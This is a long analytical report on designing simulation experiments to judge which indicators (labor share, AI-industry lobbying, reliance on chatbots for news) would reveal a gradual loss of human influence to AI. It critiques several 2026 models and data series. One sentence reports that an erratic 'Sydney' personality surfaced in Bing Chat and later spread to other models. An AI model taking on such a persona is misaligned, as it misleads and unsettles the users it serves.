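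*Exploration of the Parameter Space in Macroeconomic Models* (Naumann-Woleske, Knicker and colleagues, 2021) studied an agent-based model with 14 parameters and several DSGE models. In all of them, only a few combinations of parameters had much effect on the results. In the agent-based model, estimating the least influential combination to within 10% would take about 100,000 times as much data as estimating the most influential one that precisely. The influential combinations usually involved several parameters, so researchers who vary one parameter at a time could miss them.

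In the agent-based model, the most influential parameter combinations led toward the nearest phase transition, a boundary where the economy's behavior switches, for example from constant high unemployment to fluctuations around low unemployment. A ranking based on small parameter changes on one side of such a boundary may be wrong on the other. *Navigating through Economic Complexity* (2024) describes how to search for these boundaries by following the influential combinations.

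If a model of society behaves similarly, the combination of link strengths that determines whether shocks grow could be easier to estimate than the strength of each link separately. But Naumann-Woleske and colleagues calculated their sensitivities from runs of 20,000 time steps, and no society will have a record that long.

### A formula instead of a simulation

Canova and colleagues, like Iskrev and Ritto, rank series from the model's equations, the assumed parameter values and, for some measures, the length of the record. Neither team has to estimate the model, whereas an OSSE requires a round of data assimilation for each candidate. Some of Canova and colleagues' measures rely on simulated samples, but Iskrev and Ritto calculate theirs directly from formulas, which makes it practical to compare many sets of series under many assumptions. The formulas work best for models with linear equations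 and normally distributed shocks, and Iskrev says that other models would generally require simulated data.

Any errors in the equations carry over into the ranking. Most of the simulations that Canova and colleagues and Iskrev and Ritto ran as checks have the same limitation, because they are identical twin experiments. *The effect of observables, functional specifications, model features and shocks on identification* (Ivashchenko and Mutschler, 2019) shows that the form of the equations and the choice of shocks also affect which parameters researchers can identify.

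Canova and colleagues ran two tests with a deliberately wrong estimating model. To use all seven series, they added either measurement errors or shocks that didn't exist in the model that produced the data. The 90% ranges missed the true value for 13 of 22 parameters with measurement errors and 14 of 20 with the added shocks. Many of the ranges were also very narrow, so the extra series made the estimates look more certain than they were.

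The formulas also treat each series as an exact match for a model variable unless researchers add an error term. Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe left stock prices out of their estimation because they considered stock prices a poor match for the model's value of firms. Iskrev sets this problem aside and asks what researchers could learn from a perfect measure. An OSSE can include the representativeness error, along with publication delays and an estimating model that differs from the one used for the truth run.

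An office could use the formulas to screen a long list of indicators and save full OSSEs for the most promising ones. If a set of indicators can't distinguish two link strengths even when the equations are exactly right, there is little point in testing it in a full OSSE, where the equations contain errors.

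## Building truth runs for a society changed by AI

A weather OSSE can take its truth run from an existing forecast model. No model of a whole society is as realistic, and historical records can't replace one because no society has yet been through the change in question. An office would have to build its truth runs from a theory of how AI changes society. Kulveit and colleagues list links for such a theory, and several models from 2026 contain equations for parts of it.

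### Six links between three systems

Kulveit and colleagues describe six links, one in each direction between each pair of systems. The middle column of the table follows their account. The last column gives an opposite effect that the same link can have.

| Link | How it could reduce human influence | How it could protect it |
|---|---|---|
| Economy to state | AI companies lobby against regulation, and a government that taxes AI profits needs its citizens less | A government that lives on wage taxes has to keep workers productive and cooperative |
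| Economy to culture | Companies use marketing to make replacing people acceptable | People with incomes pay for independent media and human-made art |
| State to economy | Governments adopt AI to keep up with rivals, and people come to depend on state payments | Governments regulate companies and redistribute profits |
| State to culture | Governments control information and make it harder for people to organize | Governments fund education and protect free speech |
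| Culture to state | AI-made propaganda and ideologies change what voters want | Voters and movements demand limits on AI |
| Culture to economy | As the stigma against AI companions fades, people choose them over human company and services | Consumers boycott companies or pay extra for human work |

A truth run has to allow one policy to have opposite effects through two links. Redistribution, for example, could protect human influence in the economy while weakening it in politics.

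Each system also has its own feedback loops. In the economy, people who expect AI to take over a task stop investing in the skill, which makes the takeover more likely. In culture, AI-made material enters the training data of later models. Kulveit and colleagues note that after users posted about "Sydney", an erratic personality that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing Chat in 2023, it was easy to bring out the same personality in other companies' models. In the state, automated police and soldiers don't refuse orders for reasons of conscience, so a government that loses public support has less reason to change course.

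Rentier states, whose governments rely on oil revenue, can be less responsive to their citizens, which supports the link from the economy to the state. But Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate how much influence citizens lose for each percentage point of tax revenue they stop providing. An OSSE needs that number, or at least a plausible range for it.

### Tipping points in human ability

Three of the 2026 models concern how well people can still think and work without AI, which is mainly part of AI's effect on culture. The models differ in whether this ability declines smoothly, collapses at a threshold or improves.

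Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, use two variables that range from 0 to 1. *H* is human ability and *D* is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI. *K* is the AI's ability, which stays fixed during a run:

d*H*/d*t* = *α*(*H* + 0.01)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *βHD*

d*D*/d*t* = *γ*(*K* − *H*)*D*(1 − *D*) + *δD*²(1 − *D*)

In the first equation, people learn by practicing, learn faster if they already have some skill, and forget what they delegate. In the second, delegation grows when the AI is better than the person and when other people delegate.

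When *K* is below 1, these equations have two stable outcomes: full ability with no delegation, and no ability with full delegation. A society's starting point determines which one it reaches. Park and colleagues also simulated 100 separate people with random variation. Average ability stayed above 0.80 for *K* below 0.80, but fell to 0.59 at *K* = 0.85 and 0.16 at *K* = 0.90. The drop comes early because random variation pushes people toward dependence before the independent outcome becomes unstable at *K* = 1. Other parameter values move the threshold from about 0.85 to between 0.82 and 0.92. Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis derived from the model.

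Once *K* reaches 1, delegation grows and ability collapses, whatever the other parameters are. A set of truth runs built only on these equations would therefore assume that people become dependent as soon as AI matches experts. Outside rules can reduce the loss of ability. In the simulation with *K* = 0.9, requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI raised their final ability from 0.16 to 0.31.

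Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, also claim a threshold, but their equations don't produce one. Their three variables are human cognitive capacity (*H*), the quality of available data and the capability of AI models. People produce good data, good data improve the models, and reliance on the models then reduces human capacity. If *u* is the share of thinking that people leave to AI, the equation for human capacity, without outside help such as education, is:

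d*H*/d*t* = *a*(1 − *u*) − *buH*

Model capability doesn't appear in this equation and *u* is constant, so there is no feedback from better AI to greater reliance on it. With *u* fixed above zero, all three equations are linear and always settle at a single equilibrium. If *a* and *b* are equal, human capacity settles at (1 − *u*)/*u*, which is 4 when people leave 20% of their thinking to AI, 1.5 at 40%, 0.67 at 60% and 0.25 at 80%. Capacity is much lower when reliance is high, but it declines smoothly. To get a sudden collapse, Wu and colleagues would need to add a nonlinear feedback, for example by making reliance rise as AI improves.

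The most useful of the three for producing varied outcomes is by Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*. It divides human ability into reasoning about new problems and accumulated knowledge. Each supports the other, and AI can strengthen or weaken either connection. Suppose that AI makes reasoning fade faster by up to a fraction *n*, and increases what reasoning contributes to knowledge by up to a fraction *p*. With their parameter values, there are three possible results:

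- If *p* is less than *n*, both abilities decline.
- If *p* is between *n* and 1.89*n*, knowledge improves and reasoning declines.
- If *p* is more than 1.89*n*, both improve.

With *n* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.25, reasoning falls by 5.8 points and knowledge by 4.1 on a scale similar to IQ. With *p* = 1.2, reasoning rises by 2.3 points and knowledge by 12.2. The result depends on whether AI leads people to use their reasoning to learn or to avoid learning. However, the model describes one representative mind and includes no companies, voters or governments.

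### Politics and slow reactions

The forum model of AI companies' power, mentioned in the first section, covers more of the economy and politics. Companies gain power as their AI improves, replaces workers and wins customers. The resulting unemployment raises public awareness after about 1.5 years, and awareness leads to new policy after about another 2.5 years. Meanwhile, the companies' lobbying grows with their power and leads to "elite capture", which weakens the policy:

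effective reaction = policy strength × (1 − elite capture)

If policy reaches 60% of its full strength and capture reaches 90%, the effective reaction is 6%. In the model, the companies reach a crisis level of 60% of power between about 2031 and 2041, depending on how fast AI displaces workers. The effective reaction at that point is below 8% in every scenario.

In the model, the reaction fails because of elite capture, which the model's author calls its least well-founded part. The published scenarios vary the speed of job losses, but policy doesn't work in any of them. The model also treats AI companies as a fairly unified group, which ignores competition between the United States and China. Culture appears only as public awareness of unemployment.

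The equations in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* have a different bias. They describe the capacity of institutions to question and change what AI systems recommend:

next year's capacity = this year's capacity × (1 − 0.08 × share of decisions delegated − 0.09 if the capacity goes unused)

Capacity halves in less than four years if all decisions are delegated and the capacity is unused, but in 17 years if only half are delegated and the capacity is in use. Delegation rises as capacity falls and as AI directs more attention to dramatic events.

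The capacity equation has no term that can raise capacity, so permanent loss is an assumption and not a result. Sahoo varies the two rates and finds that institutions pass the point of no return after 8 to 12 years with high rates and 40 to 50 years with low ones. The timing is therefore uncertain, but no choice of rates could have produced a recovery. A truth run would need a term for training new experts and rebuilding agencies.

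### How much of this rests on data

Park and colleagues, who have the most data, estimated forgetting rates from four studies of people who had used automated tools. For example, students who had practiced with GPT-4 scored 17% lower on an unassisted exam after four sessions, which gives a forgetting rate of 0.047 per session. Each rate comes from a single comparison, and almost any model can match one number. The rate for pilots is especially rough because it treats 38% of pilots failing a task as an average skill loss of 38%.

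Their broader test uses 102 mathematics scores from PISA, an international school test, in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, with internet adoption as a proxy for delegation. The model explains 94.6% of the variation in scores with only three parameters, but this close fit is probably weak evidence for the model. All countries share those parameters, so the model must start each country at its own level to account for differences as large as that between Finland and Indonesia in 2003. A country's past score predicts its later ones well whether or not the internet harms learning.

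The same problem affects the comparison with simpler curves. Park and colleagues use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalizes extra parameters. Lower scores are better, and their model scores 521, against 541 for separate straight lines and 547 for exponential decay. But the parameter counts for the simpler curves include a separate level for each country, while the count for Park and colleagues' model leaves out its 15 starting levels. Including them would add about 69 points to the model's score and move it from first place to last.

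The average score for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fell by 28 points over the period, and 17 of those points were lost between 2018 and 2022, which includes the pandemic. The test also covers only the equation for ability. Park and colleagues took delegation from the internet data instead of predicting it, so they haven't tested the equation in which people delegate more as AI improves, which the threshold depends on.

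With only the OECD average, the learning rate *α* could have been anything from 0.0001 to 0.1. Data from 15 countries with different levels of internet use narrowed the range to between 0.008 and 0.038. An office that wants to estimate coupling strengths may similarly learn more by comparing countries that adopt AI at different speeds than by waiting for a longer series from one country.

Sahoo takes both rates from studies of outsourcing, skill loss and similar subjects, then checks the idea against US federal spending. Sahoo reports that spending on prevention, adjusted for inflation, fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and didn't recover when the economy did. The decline, about 3% a year, is much slower than the baseline rates of 8% and 9%. Sahoo also wrongly describes prevention as 86% of total federal spending in 2007, when $150 billion was only about 5% of it. Even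 with correct figures, spending could have fallen for many reasons other than a loss of expertise.

The table compares what the models cover and where their numbers come from.

| Model | Variables | Delays | Based on data | Assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum model | AI companies' power, awareness, policy, elite capture | 1.5 years to awareness, 2.5 more to policy | Pace of AI progress, growth of lobbying | How far capture weakens policy, level of power that counts as a crisis |
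| Park and colleagues | Human ability, delegation | None | Forgetting rates, learning rate | How people decide to delegate |
| Wu and colleagues | Human capacity, data quality, AI capability | None | Nothing | All parameters |
| Jolakoski and colleagues | Reasoning, knowledge, AI capability | None; AI adjusts almost at once | Current AI capability, from test scores | AI's effects on people, typical changes with age |
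| Sahoo | Institutional capacity, delegation, attention to dramatic events | One-year steps | Rates of lost capacity, from other settings | How attention and lost capacity increase delegation |

None of these models links the economy, the state and culture in both directions, and none could generate all three candidate indicators. The forum model includes displaced labor and lobbying but has no measure of where people get their information. Park and colleagues' delegated share is close to reliance on AI, but their model has no wages or lobbying.

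### Would people let it happen?

Most of these models leave out resistance, and the forum model includes only resistance that fails. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) makes a similar objection to the theory itself, arguing that gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes the danger worse and treat people as onlookers. But people interpret what is happening, organize and fight back. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI.

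Jedlička expects opposing camps to form, one whose jobs and businesses depend on AI and another that has lost work or autonomy because of it. Personal relationships with AI could push people either way, since some will grow attached to it and others will resent being steered. Countries will also differ. The European Union has stronger worker protection than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party has more control over companies. People may even react to AI that doesn't exist yet. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the point at which such reactions become strong enough to redirect AI's development.

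Kulveit and colleagues give grounds for a good reply. They argue that resistance loses force as people lose the means to put pressure on others. A strike works only if employers need the strikers, and a revolt is more likely to succeed if some soldiers refuse to shoot. Countries that hold back may also fall behind, which would leave the most powerful economies in the places where people have the least influence. The example of the Luddites doesn't settle the matter, because they did resist but, as Jedlička acknowledges, their resistance had little lasting direct effect.

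The disagreement is therefore largely about timing. In the forum model, a society needs four years to turn job losses into policy. If workers' bargaining power halves every ten years, they still have 76% of it when the policy arrives, compared with 25% if it halves every two years. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth. Jedlička's point about anticipation matters here because people who organize before they lose their jobs start with all of their bargaining power.

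Jedlička doesn't turn these mechanisms into equations and concedes that society could follow the gradual path for a long time before a sudden revolt. A truth run could represent both positions by including resistance whose strength depends on how much the economy and the state still need people. How fast that need declines would be one of the uncertain parameters.

### A usable set of truth runs

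The requirements below are a proposal, adapted from weather practice to a subject with much weaker theory.

An office needs several model structures rather than one model with different parameter values. One might have smooth declines and another tipping points. Some should allow lost skills and institutions to recover, and some should include organized resistance. Researchers can then run fraternal twin experiments, generating data from one structure and estimating with another. The models should also include a variable for each indicator the researchers want to test.

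The truth runs must include some in which people keep their influence. If every run ended in disempowerment, an estimating model that always predicted disempowerment would always be right, and no indicator could improve its predictions. The set must also include runs in which familiar warning signs mislead, such as one where labor's share of income falls sharply while voters keep control of the government. Without such runs, labor's share would look like a better measure of power than it is.

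Every coupling needs a prior range that includes zero and, where checks are plausible, negative values. The choice of range affects the result before any data arrive. In the toy model from the first section, a loss of influence grows if the coupling strength *k* is above 0.1. If researchers consider all values between 0 and 0.2 equally likely, half the runs end in growing losses. If they extend the range down to −0.1 to allow for checks and balances, only a third do. Researchers should therefore publish the share of runs that end in disempowerment along with any ranking of indicators, and repeat the ranking with other ranges.

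Finally, the models should reproduce past episodes that researchers didn't use to build them. Weather researchers can compare a truth run with decades of detailed observations, while an office would have a few well-documented cases:

- Oil states can test whether governments become less responsive when they don't need citizens' taxes.
- South Korea and Taiwan can test the reverse, since Kulveit and colleagues link their democratization to earlier investment in education and the rule of law.
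- The tobacco industry influenced policy and public opinion for decades, but many governments eventually restricted smoking. A model in which corporate influence never weakens would fail this test.

Such checks can rule out bad models but can't confirm good ones, because in all of these cases governments and companies still needed large numbers of human workers, officials and soldiers. Two models can match the past equally well and predict completely different outcomes when that need disappears. The office should keep both in the set, because an indicator that could distinguish them early would be especially valuable.

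## What the three indicators measure

Once an office has its truth runs, it needs an observation operator for each indicator. Labor share, lobbying spend and reliance on AI for information all have some published data, so the office can base its synthetic errors and delays on real records.

### Labor share

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Productivity and Costs* (2026), defines labor share as the percentage of output that workers receive as compensation, including wages and benefits. The headline figure covers only nonfarm businesses, which produced about 76% of US GDP in 2025, so it is narrower than a share of national income. In the third quarter of 2026 it was 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

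The bureau publishes a figure about five weeks after each quarter ends and revises it a month later. The first release is sometimes late. The Productivity Institute, a British research group, notes that a 43-day government shutdown delayed the figure for the third quarter of 2025 until 8 January 2026, 100 days after the quarter ended.

Revisions are a bigger problem than delays. This table shows how the 2026 figures have changed:

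| Quarter of 2026 | First published | After one revision | Implied by the November data |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 54.1% | 53.7% | about 54.0% |
| Second | 52.9% | 52.8% | about 53.4% |
| Third | 53.0% | due 8 December | 53.0% |

The first-quarter figures come from Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed, and Quartz (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics published 52.9% for the second quarter in August, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered it to 52.8% in September. The last column is an estimate from the bureau's revised indexes. Labor share is proportional to labor cost per unit of output divided by the price of output, so for the second quarter:

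53.0 × (124.6 / 132.0) / (124.4 / 132.7) = 53.4

In the revised data, labor share fell from about 53.4% to 53.0%, but the headline figures from September and November show a rise from 52.8% to 53.0%. The synthetic data should therefore include each figure as first released, followed by its revisions.

The errors also persist across quarters. The November release included new national accounts data that changed the figures back to 2021, so many quarters had shared part of the same error. Collecting more quarters of data doesn't average out such an error, just as adding more readings wouldn't for satellite instruments that share a fault.

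Estimating the pay of self-employed people adds another error. Nobody can observe how much of a shop owner's income is pay for work and how much is profit, so the bureau assumes that owners earn the same per hour as employees in their sector. Suppose employees work 90% of all hours and receive 48% of output. The bureau would credit 5.3% to owners, who work the other 10% of hours, for a total of 53.3%. If owners actually earn 20% less per hour than employees, the true total is 52.3%. A constant error of one point would do little harm, because it wouldn't affect the trend. But if AI cuts the earnings of freelance translators and illustrators faster than those of employees, the error will grow when the office most needs an accurate figure.

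The bureau also publishes separate figures for nonfinancial corporations, which avoid this problem because the sector contains no unincorporated businesses. FRED's *Nonfinancial Corporations Sector* (2026), from the St. Louis Federal Reserve's database, shows that employees' share in that sector fell by 0.7% in the year to the third quarter of 2025. But these corporations produce only about 51% of GDP, and their figures for the second quarter of 2026 came out four weeks after those for nonfarm business.

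### Why an exact figure can be a poor observation

Labor share would be a weak measure of AI's effect even if it were never revised and required no guesses about owners' pay, because factors other than AI also affect it. Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) attributes the decades-long decline to weaker unions, the move of manufacturing jobs abroad and other forces, and more recently to automation and possibly AI.

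Prices can also move labor share within months, because labor share equals hourly pay divided by output per hour and by the price of output. In the second quarter of 2026, hourly pay rose at an annual rate of 4.0%, output per hour at 2.1% and prices at 7.0%. Labor share fell by about 0.6 points. If prices had risen at 3% and nothing else had changed, it would have fallen by less than 0.2 points. Most of the drop reflects a burst of inflation, which can have many causes.

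A simple observation operator is:

published labor share = 54 − *a* × *e* + other causes + revision error

Here *e* is the loss of human influence in the economy since the start of the run, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and *a* is how many points labor share falls when the loss is complete. Nobody knows *a*, so the office should try a range of values. Labor share could overstate the loss, because people who own shares in AI companies might keep some economic influence without earning wages. It could also understate the loss if a few very well-paid AI engineers keep labor share high while millions of other workers lose their bargaining power.

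The term for other causes can be large. The bureau's revised indexes imply that labor share fell by an average of 0.17 points a quarter from early 2024 to the third quarter of 2026, and that the quarterly changes typically differed from that average by about 0.3 points. Suppose that other causes push labor share up or down at random by 0.3 points each quarter, and that these changes accumulate. After *n* quarters, the typical drift is 0.3 × √*n*. If AI lowers labor share by 0.05 points a quarter, its total effect after *n* quarters is 0.05 × *n*, and this is twice the typical drift when:

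*n* = (2 × 0.3 / 0.05)² = 144 quarters, or 36 years

That estimate assumes exact measurement. If AI caused the whole 0.17-point decline, the wait would be only about three years. The wait would also be shorter if labor share tends to return to a normal level after a disturbance, because the drift wouldn't keep growing.

Data on prices, union membership and trade would shorten the wait, because the estimating model could then account for part of the drift. More accurate bookkeeping wouldn't shorten the wait, but comparing industries that face the same inflation and adopt AI at different speeds might.

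### AI-industry lobbying

The Lobbying Disclosure Act requires companies that lobby the US federal government to report their spending within 20 days of the end of each quarter. OpenSecrets, a nonprofit research group, compiles the filings into totals by company and industry. The two best-known AI developers have reported more in each quarter of 2026:

| Company | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
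|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | $1.97 million | $2.11 million |
| OpenAI | $1.0 million | $1.20 million | $1.53 million |
| Together | $2.6 million | $3.17 million | $3.64 million |

The figures come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), Quartz (2026) and Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). By midyear Anthropic had spent more on lobbying than in all of 2025.

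The total depends heavily on what counts as the AI industry. Adding the chipmaker Nvidia raises the third-quarter figure to $5.79 million. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, though Meta also lobbies on subjects unrelated to AI. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) gives a first-quarter total of $20 million for 11 technology companies and their trade associations.

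An office could count by subject instead. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026), lobbying firms earned $37.2 million from AI-related work in the last quarter of 2025 and almost $130 million over the year. These figures include clients in any industry, such as banks or hospital chains that lobby on AI. But they may also include money for other subjects if a contract covers AI along with taxes and trade. An office could reasonably use either approach, as long as it doesn't switch between them.

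Companies also use different accounting rules. Nvidia reports under a tax-code definition, which also covers state and grassroots lobbying, while OpenAI and Anthropic use the definition in the lobbying law. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, put the three companies' third-quarter total at about $7.5 million, 30% more than the $5.79 million in their filings. The accounting methods don't explain this gap, although Infobae attributes it to them, because the filed amounts have the same sum whichever method each company used. POGO must have counted something else, possibly payments to outside lobbying firms.

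Infobae's figures for Nvidia are also inconsistent. They imply that Nvidia spent about $2.49 million in the first quarter, more than the third-quarter figure of $2.15 million that Infobae calls a record. At least one of the figures must use a different basis. The combined filings of Anthropic and OpenAI are a better choice for a simulation, because both companies use the same method.

### What the filings miss

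Election spending doesn't appear in lobbying filings. Arab48's *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي تضخ ملايين الدولارات للتأثير في انتخابات الكونغرس الأميركي* (2026) reports on The Intercept's investigation of two networks of political action committees, which raise money to influence elections. The networks spent $50.7 million in the 2026 congressional primaries and about $8.5 million before the general election. Anthropic and OpenAI together reported spending $9.4 million on lobbying in the first three quarters of the year.

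The comparison is rough because the networks have other donors too, but the filings may capture only about a seventh of the money in an election year. They probably capture a much larger share in a year without a federal election, so a model that treats the share as fixed would give a wrong estimate of how the total changes between the two.

The two networks also have opposing aims. Leading the Future, backed by OpenAI's president and several of its investors, wants lighter regulation. Public First, supported by people linked to Anthropic, wants stricter rules. In one New York district, spending for and against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had drafted an AI bill, reached $21.3 million. Total spending measures the size of the fight. To measure the net push for weaker rules, the office would need to subtract spending by the side that wants stricter rules from spending by the side that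 wants weaker ones.

Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that listing a subject in a lobbying filing doesn't show whether a company supports or opposes a proposal, and that spending doesn't show whether the company got the outcome it wanted.

Companies may spend more because they are losing. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) notes that the third-quarter increase came as the industry faced criticism from both parties and the prospect of more regulation. Public opposition can also reduce spending. The Intercept links the drop before the general election to voters' objections to data centers and worries about jobs. In a poll that Arab48 cites, about three-quarters of likely voters said they would be less inclined to back a candidate supported by AI-linked committees.

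An observation operator for lobbying therefore needs at least two causes:

filed spending = *m* × (*u* × companies' economic power + *v* × threat of regulation) + error

*m* is the share of all political spending that the filings capture, while *u* and *v* set how strongly companies respond to each cause. If *u* and *v* are both 2, a power of 1.0 and a threat of 0.5 produce total spending of 3.0, as do a power of 0.7 and a threat of 0.8. Identical filings could therefore come from a stronger industry facing less opposition or a weaker one facing more. A count of AI bills in Congress would help distinguish the two cases.

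Lobbying stands for the model variable that measures how much effort companies put into turning economic power into political power. That variable doesn't measure how much influence citizens have lost.

### Reliance on AI for information

The Reuters Institute (2026) at the University of Oxford publishes the Digital News Report every June, based on a YouGov survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Its chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of people use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% in 2025. Only 1% call AI their main source of news. Weekly use is 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest.

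The growth came mostly from parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America, and Southern and Eastern Europe. Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists, reports that use wasn't rising in the United States or the United Kingdom. If an office combined the global figure with American data on labor share and lobbying, its model would include a rise in reliance that didn't happen in the United States.

Random sampling error is small for the global figure but larger for a single market. With roughly 2,000 respondents per market, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points for a share of 10%, and about 1 point for the change between two years. A two-point rise in one market could therefore be chance. The survey usually takes place in January and February, so the answers are about four months old when published, and the next results come out a year later.

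The survey also misses a lot of people's reliance on AI, because news is only part of the information they get from it. Across six countries, weekly use of generative AI for any purpose grew from 18% to 34% between 2024 and 2025. Search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results, and people who read them may not count that as using a chatbot. Some people will also misremember what they did.

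Weekly use has a further weakness. It can reach nearly 100% while people still get most of their information elsewhere. Suppose everyone looks for news 20 times a week and turns to AI with probability *r* each time. The observation operator is:

weekly use = 1 − (1 − *r*)²⁰

| Share of searches for news that go to AI (*r*) | People who use AI for news at least once a week |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10% |
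| 1% | 18% |
| 5% | 64% |
| 20% | 99% |
| 50% | almost 100% |

In this model, the indicator rises quickly at first and then levels off, although the difference between 20% and 100% reliance is what matters for human influence. Real people differ in how much they rely on AI, and the 1% who call it their main source already rely on it much more than average. The share of people who call AI their main source would probably change little at low levels of reliance and more at high ones, so an office should collect both indicators.

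Asking people whether they check the original source could be better still. In 27 markets, 9% of respondents use chatbots for news, and 4% of all respondents say they always or often click through to the source. That leaves about 5% who use chatbots for news without regularly doing so. The Reuters Institute warns that people may give socially desirable answers, so the true share could be higher than 5%.

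The Reuters Institute also asks about trust, which would help a model of this kind distinguish trust from its effect on behavior. Only 20% of people trust news from chatbots, but 44% of users do, compared with 17% of everyone else. The survey can't show whether trust leads people to use chatbots or using them builds trust. Interviewing the same people every year would help answer that.

Another source for the United States is the Pew Research Center, a polling organization that has asked Americans how often they get news from chatbots, with answers ranging from "often" to "never." These answers require a separate operator because someone who "rarely" gets news from a chatbot may or may not have done so in the past week.

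### A change of wording

The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses every two weeks whether they use AI. It used to ask whether they used AI to produce goods or services. In November 2025 it broadened the question to cover any business function, such as marketing or bookkeeping, so some companies could correctly switch their answer from "no" to "yes" without changing how they used AI.

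Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of companies use AI to make their products and another 8% use it only for other work. A few months later, the first figure has risen to 11% and the second hasn't changed. The published series goes from 10% under the old question to 19% under the new one. Adoption appears to have risen by 9 points, but the share of companies using AI in production rose by only 1 point.

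The false jump can badly distort an estimate of a coupling strength. Suppose labor share fell by 0.3 points over the same months, entirely because of the actual 1-point rise in adoption. The correct estimate is then a fall of 0.3 points in labor share for each point of adoption. A model fitted to the uncorrected published series would give 0.3 / 9, or about 0.03, which is a ninth of the correct value.

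The best precaution is to ask a random half of the sample the old question and the other half the new one for several rounds. The difference between the halves shows how much of the jump comes from the wording. If nobody did that, researchers can add an unknown one-time step to the observation operator at the date of the change. This keeps the wording change from distorting the estimate of the link, but the step would also absorb any real jump in adoption at that date.

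Surveys about AI will probably need new wording often, because the products change quickly. A question about "chatbots" may make little sense in five years if most people get information from AI built into search engines, phones and cars. Realistic synthetic observations should include the breaks in the data that these wording changes cause.

### Indicators that nobody collects regularly

Besides choosing from existing data, an office could set up three other measurements that would be closer to what the models need, though each would take some work.

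**Official decisions drafted by AI.** A benefits agency could draw a random sample of 400 closed cases each quarter and check the software logs to see whether AI drafted the decision, which would give a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points. The agency would also need to record how often officials changed the result. If AI drafts 60% of decisions at each of two agencies, but officials change the result in 20% of those drafts at one and 1% at the other, people have kept far more control at the first. The main obstacles are access to confidential files, software that doesn't keep the necessary logs, and the lack of an agreed definition of "drafted."

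**Ability to work without AI.** Park and colleagues' model has a variable for human ability, but surveys mostly ask people how they feel about their skills. An office could test the same group of workers every year on doing tasks without AI and on finding errors planted in AI answers. The office would have to start before most of the group relied heavily on AI, pay people to stay in the study, and write new tasks of equal difficulty each year.

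Congress could require companies to state in their lobbying filings whether they support or oppose each bill and roughly how much they spent on it. The filings would then show the direction of the pressure as well as its size. Companies that spend heavily on lobbying would have reason to oppose this change in the law.

Dashboards such as *Tracking AI Influence* can also make existing indicators more useful. They would help researchers most if they kept every published version of a figure, with the release date and the exact wording of the question, because researchers need these records to reconstruct what an observer knew at the time.

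### Values for a simulation

The table below gives starting values for synthetic observations. The entries marked "assumed" are guesses, and the office should vary them. The 0.4-point error for labor share is also rough, because it comes from revisions to only two quarters.

| | Labor share | Lobbying spend | Reliance on AI for information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series | US nonfarm businesses | Federal filings by Anthropic and OpenAI | Weekly use of chatbots for news |
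| Model variable | Human influence in the economy | Companies' effort to gain political power | Share of information that people get through AI |
| Latest value | 53.0%, third quarter of 2026 | $3.64 million, third quarter of 2026 | 10%, average for 48 markets, 2026 |
| Earlier value | About 53.9%, third quarter of 2025 | $2.6 million, first quarter of 2026 | 7%, 2025 |
| Frequency | Quarterly | Quarterly | Yearly |
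| Delay | 5 weeks, occasionally 14 | 3 weeks | About 4 months |
| Short-term error | 0.4 points at first release, partly shared between quarters | 5% (assumed) | 0.7 points in each country |
| Lasting error | Owners' pay, up to 1 point (assumed) | Filings capture 10% to 50% of political spending (assumed) | Survey captures 50% to 100% of use (assumed) |
| Other causes of change | 0.3 points a quarter, accumulating | Bills and elections, 20% a quarter (assumed) | New wording every 5 years (assumed) |

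## Ranking the three indicators in a worked example

Once an office has truth runs, observation operators and realistic errors, it can run the experiment. The full procedure takes a lot of computing, but a formula can replace most of that computing if the model is nearly linear. The example below applies the formula to an imaginary society with three links. The numbers are invented, so the ranking illustrates the method and isn't evidence about which indicator a real office should collect.

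### The full procedure

The office first chooses the quantity it wants to know, such as how fast a loop between the economy, politics and culture grows. It then repeats the experiment from the first section many times, with new coupling strengths each time:

1. Draw each coupling strength at random from its prior range. If there are several model structures, draw one of those too.
2. Run the truth model with those strengths and generate the synthetic observations.
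3. Assimilate the existing data alone, then with each candidate's data added. The estimating model starts from the prior and doesn't know the true strengths.
4. For every estimate, record the posterior spread and the actual error, which is the distance between the estimate and the true value.
5. Start again from step 1, many times over, then average the results and rank the candidates.

Drawing new strengths each time keeps the ranking from depending on a single simulated history. The odd result for levee height in the flood experiments may have depended on one.

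The office needs both numbers in step 4 because the spread measures only the uncertainty that the estimating system calculates for its own estimates. If a candidate reduces the spread from 0.03 to 0.02 but the typical error stays at 0.03, the estimates are no more accurate, and the spread now understates their error. The office should therefore rank candidates by actual error and use the spread to check whether the calculated uncertainty matches that error.

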